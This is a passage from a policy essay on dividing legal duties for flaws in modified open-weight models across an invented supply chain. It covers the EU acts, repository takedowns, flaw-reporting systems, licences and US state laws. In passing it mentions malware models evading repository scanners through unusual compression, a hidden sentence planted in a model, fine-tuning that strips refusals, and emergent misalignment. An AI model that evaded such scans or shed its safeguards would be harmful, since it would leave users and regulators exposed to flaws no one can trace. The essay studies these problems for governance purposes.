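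The European Commission hasn't settled how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap. It adopted its general guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that later guidance may address the overlap. Minutes of the Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) show that officials were working on separate guidance on the overlap, including incident reporting, and hoped to adopt it by the end of 2026.

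### The light rules for open-source stewards

Even if weights count as software, A might owe very little. The Act has a separate category for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, is an obvious example. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop, but authorities can't fine it for failing to. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that nobody had formally defined this role before the Act, which leaves many questions about its duties.

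One of those questions is whether an open-weight model counts as open source for this purpose. The Act requires open-source software to have public source code, and the Commission reasons in its draft that nobody can practically modify software without it. But B modified A's model without seeing A's training code.

A could also count as a full manufacturer if it gives the weights away to make money from other services. It would then have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. Private individuals who publish free software, possibly including C, have no duties under the Act.

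| Party | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | No duty to warn or repair, unless the model has systemic risk | Nothing if weights aren't software; otherwise a steward's or manufacturer's duties |
| B and D | None | None, unless weights are software and they supply them commercially |
| C | None | None if C is a hobbyist |
| E | Whatever its agreement with F requires | Probably none, since it sells a service |
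| F | Correct the tool, tell employers and report serious incidents, from December 2027 | If employers install the tool, report exploitation now and repair flaws from December 2027 |

F is the only party with a clear duty to repair anything, but it can't retrain the model. It would have to filter the inputs, persuade E to replace the file, or switch to another model.

### What repositories remove

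Hugging Face could reach more people than F, because it can put a warning on a model's page or take the file down. It already scans uploads, but mainly for malicious code. CMS reports that security researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that ran such code when loaded, and that the platform's scanning partner had recorded around 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings. Using an unusual compression format was enough to get past the scanners. These scans would not detect the hidden sentence, because it involves no malicious code.

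Removal for harmful behaviour looks much less systematic. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face took down some, but not all, of the models a journalist had flagged. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it removed models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. These reports don't give an overall rate of removal, and cases that attract journalists may not be typical.

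The best-documented mass removal happened on another platform, Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on image models designed to recreate real people. It gave uploaders little notice before removing the models, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face.

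These users wanted to keep the models. Most companies would be glad to replace a faulty one, so the hidden sentence wouldn't prompt the same effort to preserve copies. But the case shows that removing a model from one site may only move it to another, and that advance notice can make the move easier. Repositories could share the hashes of banned files and block exact copies. Quantising a file changes its hash, though, so they would also need the slower methods of comparing weights.

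### Sending one report to everyone

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed three changes to how people disclose AI flaws: standard reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the shared infrastructure could work. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3".

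This would suit open-weight models better than the usual private report, because A wouldn't need to know who had downloaded its model. B could subscribe to the label for A's model, and C to the labels for A's, B's and D's models. But an attacker could also subscribe and get the sensitive details, unless the centre checked who its subscribers were.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their 2026 survey, puts part of this into practice. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, and put an early demonstration online. A reporter fills in one form, with six required fields, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and public registries at once. The forms they surveyed had between seven and 53 fields, and several accepted only security vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw,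 so it could take both the hidden sentence and the lower scores for people over 50.

The form works best when the reporter knows which model is at fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version and how the reporter accessed it, such as through a website or inside another company's product. Someone who finds the hidden sentence through F's tool may know only the tool's name, so the report would go to F. F could identify E, but the report would reach A only if E and C had kept records.

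The warning would also have to reach modifiers further down the chain that no developer knows about. Hugging Face is probably best placed to reach them, since every uploader has an account there. It could automatically subscribe C to warnings about B's and D's models when C names those models as parents, but it couldn't make C read the warnings.

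## How else could the duties be divided?

Hugging Face could send C a warning about B's model, but under the AI Act C would be free to ignore it. Researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed other ways to divide the duties. Some proposals would regulate everyone who modifies a model, and others would make original developers restrict modification. Duties could also depend on the risk a change creates, on the terms of a licence, or on computation thresholds like those in several US states.

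A duty works best when assigned to someone who knows about the problem, can act on it, is easy to find and can bear the cost. Each party in the invented chain has only some of these qualities. B knows what was in its support records but may be a small company. A is easy to find and probably has money but doesn't know what B did. C can repeat its merge in minutes but may be an abandoned account.

### Regulating the people who modify models

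Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give arguments for and against regulating modifiers directly. Their main argument in favour is that modifiers can otherwise undo what the law requires of original developers. If A has to train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and B's fine-tuning removes the refusals, a regulator with powers only over A can do little about it. With direct duties, careful modifiers would also know what to check. Even a duty to register would give regulators a better idea of who modifies models.

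The main argument against giving modifiers these duties is that there are so many modifiers. Testing each of the roughly 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models for eight hours would take 1.2 million hours, mostly spent on models that hardly anyone downloads. Williams and colleagues expect compliance costs to hurt small companies most, and some modifiers to leave the market or ignore the rules. They also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

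They therefore sketch a much narrower rule. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and at least one of these conditions was met:

- the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly;
- the modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in a dangerous skill.

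Such a modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with it. Heavy use of computation could also be a reason for concern. The proposal gives the example of a tenth of the threshold for regulating original models. If that threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of it would be about 20,000 times what B used.

B would probably have no duties under this rule, because A's model isn't powerful enough to be regulated. Even if it were, the word "knowingly" would give B a reason not to test whether fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals. B would meet the first condition if it found out they had weakened and published the model anyway, but it might not if it never tested. Regulators could reply that published research on fine-tuning gives everyone reason to believe there is a risk, but then the rule would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes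 a regulated model.

### Making original developers restrict changes

Rules could instead require original developers to prevent dangerous modifications. Williams and colleagues list several ways to do this. A developer could check customers' identities, monitor their training data, revoke access, or block fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of computation, such as 10% of the original amount. It could also build in a safety margin for the changes customers are likely to make.

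Most of these measures require the developer to keep the weights private, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models. A could make people identify themselves before downloading the model, but anyone who did could post a copy elsewhere. A can still test likely modifications before release, leave a wider safety margin and explain on its model card which changes are dangerous.

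Closed models pose problems too. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful changes, or store and read much more of their data to prove that it complies. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do, unless the law covers whoever controls both.

The economic argument for starting with original developers is stronger. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, appeal to the principle that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. One developer can fix a fault at its source so that a thousand companies don't each have to. The argument works well for faults already in A's model, but not for faults that come from B's support records, which A never sees.

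Williams and colleagues recommend a gradual approach. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and any law for original developers should make them consider how others might modify their models. Lawmakers should add duties for modifiers only if modified models still cause enough harm to justify them. This is sensible for a regulator with few staff, but it depends on someone noticing that a harmful model had been modified. Many cases would probably go unnoticed because records of which models were built from which are currently poor.

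### Judging a change by its risk

Hacker and Holweg would regulate some modifiers without waiting for more evidence of harm. Their "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the existing threshold, so a modifier becomes a provider if its training uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. A modifier would also become a provider if a structured review finds that the change creates a major risk or substantially increases one.

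The review is partly based on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The documentation duties would apply if the change increased any risk relevant to the AI Act, such as discrimination. The safety duties for the most capable models would apply only if the change affected systemic risk.

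Hacker and Holweg rejected two simpler tests. One would treat every fine-tune as substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise, which they consider too burdensome for small companies. The other would treat small fine-tunes as harmless by default, which ignores the evidence that a little training can badly change a model's behaviour.

B would probably become a provider under the hybrid test, although it used only 1/5,000 of the computation that the Commission's threshold requires. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a model fine-tuned on news reports falsely accuses a real person of a crime. They consider the fine-tuning a substantial change regardless of how much computation it used, because a review would have revealed the personal data in the reports. B's support records contain personal data too, and B could easily foresee that its model might repeat or garble that data.

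C's position is less clear, because the summary table of modifications doesn't include merging or quantisation. C used almost no computation, so whether it is a provider depends on the review. If B's model card mentions support records, C should foresee that the merged model might reveal personal data, and could become a provider. If the card is blank, C would probably find nothing, however carefully it looked. If C is a hobbyist with no commercial activity, it isn't a provider under either test.

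The hybrid test is also harder to avoid than a rule based on computation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies might adjust a system's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they haven't substantially modified it, even when the effect is the same. Hacker and Holweg would count a change of instructions as substantial if it created a major risk, for example by telling the model to produce hate speech.

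The test's weakness is that a review finds only the problems the reviewer can imagine. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on the size of a change, but a desk review is likely to miss unexpected effects like that. B would have to run its model to find them. The test's legal basis is also uncertain. Hacker and Holweg derive the test by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems, and accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

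A modifier who became a provider would mostly have to write documents, so Hacker and Holweg also propose a new intermediate set of duties. Modifiers who make substantial changes would have to evaluate the risks before release, with larger changes requiring more evaluation. For minor changes, an internal review and a written record would be enough.

### One definition, shared tests and a register

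Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider by modifying a model to also count as its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. They argue that the AI Act should define a substantial modification for both laws because it is the more specific safety law. B would then have to analyse its change only once. But a single definition would help injured people only if courts also adopted the risk-based test. If courts used the Commission's computation threshold for liability instead, B might count as neither a provider nor a manufacturer.

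They also propose joint testing. A would test its original model and publish the results, and B would repeat the same tests on its own version and add others for its intended use. Any difference in the results of the shared tests would help show whose work caused a fault.

This comparison is straightforward with two parties but harder after a merge. Suppose older applicants score on average 1 point lower than younger ones in A's model, 7 points lower in B's, 1 point lower in D's and 4 points lower in C's. B's fine-tuning is clearly the main source of the gap. But C's model is fairer than one of its parents and less fair than the other, so the comparison doesn't show how much C is to blame.

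Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of original models and a voluntary register of modified ones, so that such comparisons would be possible years later. If a developer hadn't deposited its original model, a court would presume it was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise, though this would need a new law. In the invented chain, A's weights are already public, so a record of B's and C's versions would be more useful. But C has little reason to join a voluntary register, and a company that knows it has weakened a model's refusals has even less reason.

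### Passing duties on through a licence

A can set conditions through a licence without waiting for a legislature. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) let people use and alter a model but forbid certain uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had these licences, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source ones. Some companies write their own terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use. In principle, a similar licence from A could bind everyone down to F.

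In practice, a model's licence terms rarely carry over to the applications that use it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that the code loaded the model, then compared the model's licence with the application's. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. When a model had a machine-learning licence, which often restricts how people may use the model, the application kept that kind of licence in only 0.4% of cases.

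The 35.5% figure is probably too high as an estimate of actual breaches. Two older sets of compatibility rules found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links, although those rules weren't designed for use restrictions. A program that only downloads a model when it runs may not be redistributing the model, in which case its author could be free to choose any licence for the code. The 0.4% figure is more informative, because it suggests that someone reading an application's licence will almost never learn about the model's restrictions.

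Licence terms also get looser from a parent model to the models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of licences that fit 84% of the licence changes between parent and derived models. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were Gemma, Llama or RAIL-type licences, and changes tended to run from these towards more permissive ones.

Much of this is probably carelessness. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than including the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled with such a licence didn't include the full text. Even when a model included everything required, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. People who neglect conditions this easy to meet are unlikely to pass on ones that restrict their customers.

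Normally only the rights holder can enforce a licence. The 2026 study notes that open-source conditions have been enforceable under copyright law, so A might be able to sue C for publishing a model without the required terms. But it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, A would need a contract with C. The rejected bookkeeper can't sue anyone under A's licence. A would have to notice the breach, find C and pay lawyers to protect other people, and a developer that benefits from wide use of its models has little reason to do that.

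The AI Act also discourages broad restrictions, because its open-source exemption allows only proportionate bans on seriously risky uses. Some licences go further. Gemma's terms, for example, restrict the generation of pornography, much of which is legal. A licence that banned risky fine-tuning, one of the options Williams and colleagues list, would fit the exemption even less well, because a free licence has to let people modify the model.

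Losing the exemption isn't entirely bad for safety, because A would then have to document its model for companies that build on it. Those documents might help F more than a licence term that C had already deleted.

### Counting computation in US state laws

California's legislature passed the first major US bill on this subject, SB 1047, in 2024. If a company fine-tuned a regulated model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new regulated model with that company as its developer. Below that level, the altered model would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duty of reasonable care would have extended to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*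 (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. It doesn't appear to repeat SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives.

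New York's RAISE Act originally also covered any model distilled from a frontier model (one above the threshold), so a company could have come under the law with a small, cheap model. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the final version removed this rule and took its definition almost word for word from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

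California and New York impose some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG.

None of these laws would affect the invented chain, because training A's model took less than a hundredth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The laws are also unclear about small changes to much larger models. Suppose a small company uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train. Davis Polk explains that the count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so the total is above the threshold. This could make the small company a frontier developer, though it would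 avoid the duties reserved for companies with high revenue. California's law seems to avoid this result, because it defines a frontier developer by how much computation the developer itself used.

Federal law could override all of this. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws, impose a duty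 of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

Neither draft appears to have become law. The Senate's proposed duty of care could matter more for modified models than another computation threshold would, because a court might ask whether a careful developer would have expected others to fine-tune its model.

### Comparing the options

Duties could also fall on repositories. Williams and colleagues leave open whether repositories need regulation. Hacker and Holweg would give hosting services duties like those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, including providing ways for people to report harmful models. The table's last four columns apply the four tests.

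| Who would have the duty | Do they know? | Can they act? | Are they easy to find? | Can they bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every modifier: B, C, D and E | About their own change, but rarely about earlier ones | Yes, by testing and redoing their work | Companies are, anonymous accounts aren't | A short test, yes; a full evaluation, often not |
| Original developer: A | Not about other people's data | Mostly before release | Yes | Usually |
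| Modifiers whose change is risky: B, perhaps C | B does; C only if B disclosed its data | Yes | B probably is; C may not be | The review, yes; later duties, less certain |
| Everyone bound by A's licence | Only if the terms survive | Yes, by avoiding banned uses | Often not | Yes, but A has to pay for enforcement |
| Developers covered by US state laws | About their own models | Mostly before release | Yes | The largest can |
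| Repositories | Who uploaded a model, but not what its weights contain | Yes, by warning users or removing files | Yes | Large ones can |

Hacker and Holweg's test works best for B, which has the records and the original model and could retrain in a day or two. None of the options works well for C if it is anonymous and received no information from B. The state laws do well on the last two tests largely because they exclude almost everyone who modifies a model. That exclusion also limits their effect on modified models.

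Whether a party can afford its duties also depends on how much the law requires. C could ask its merged model a few hundred questions for almost nothing, but it couldn't afford the risk assessments that California expects from a frontier developer.
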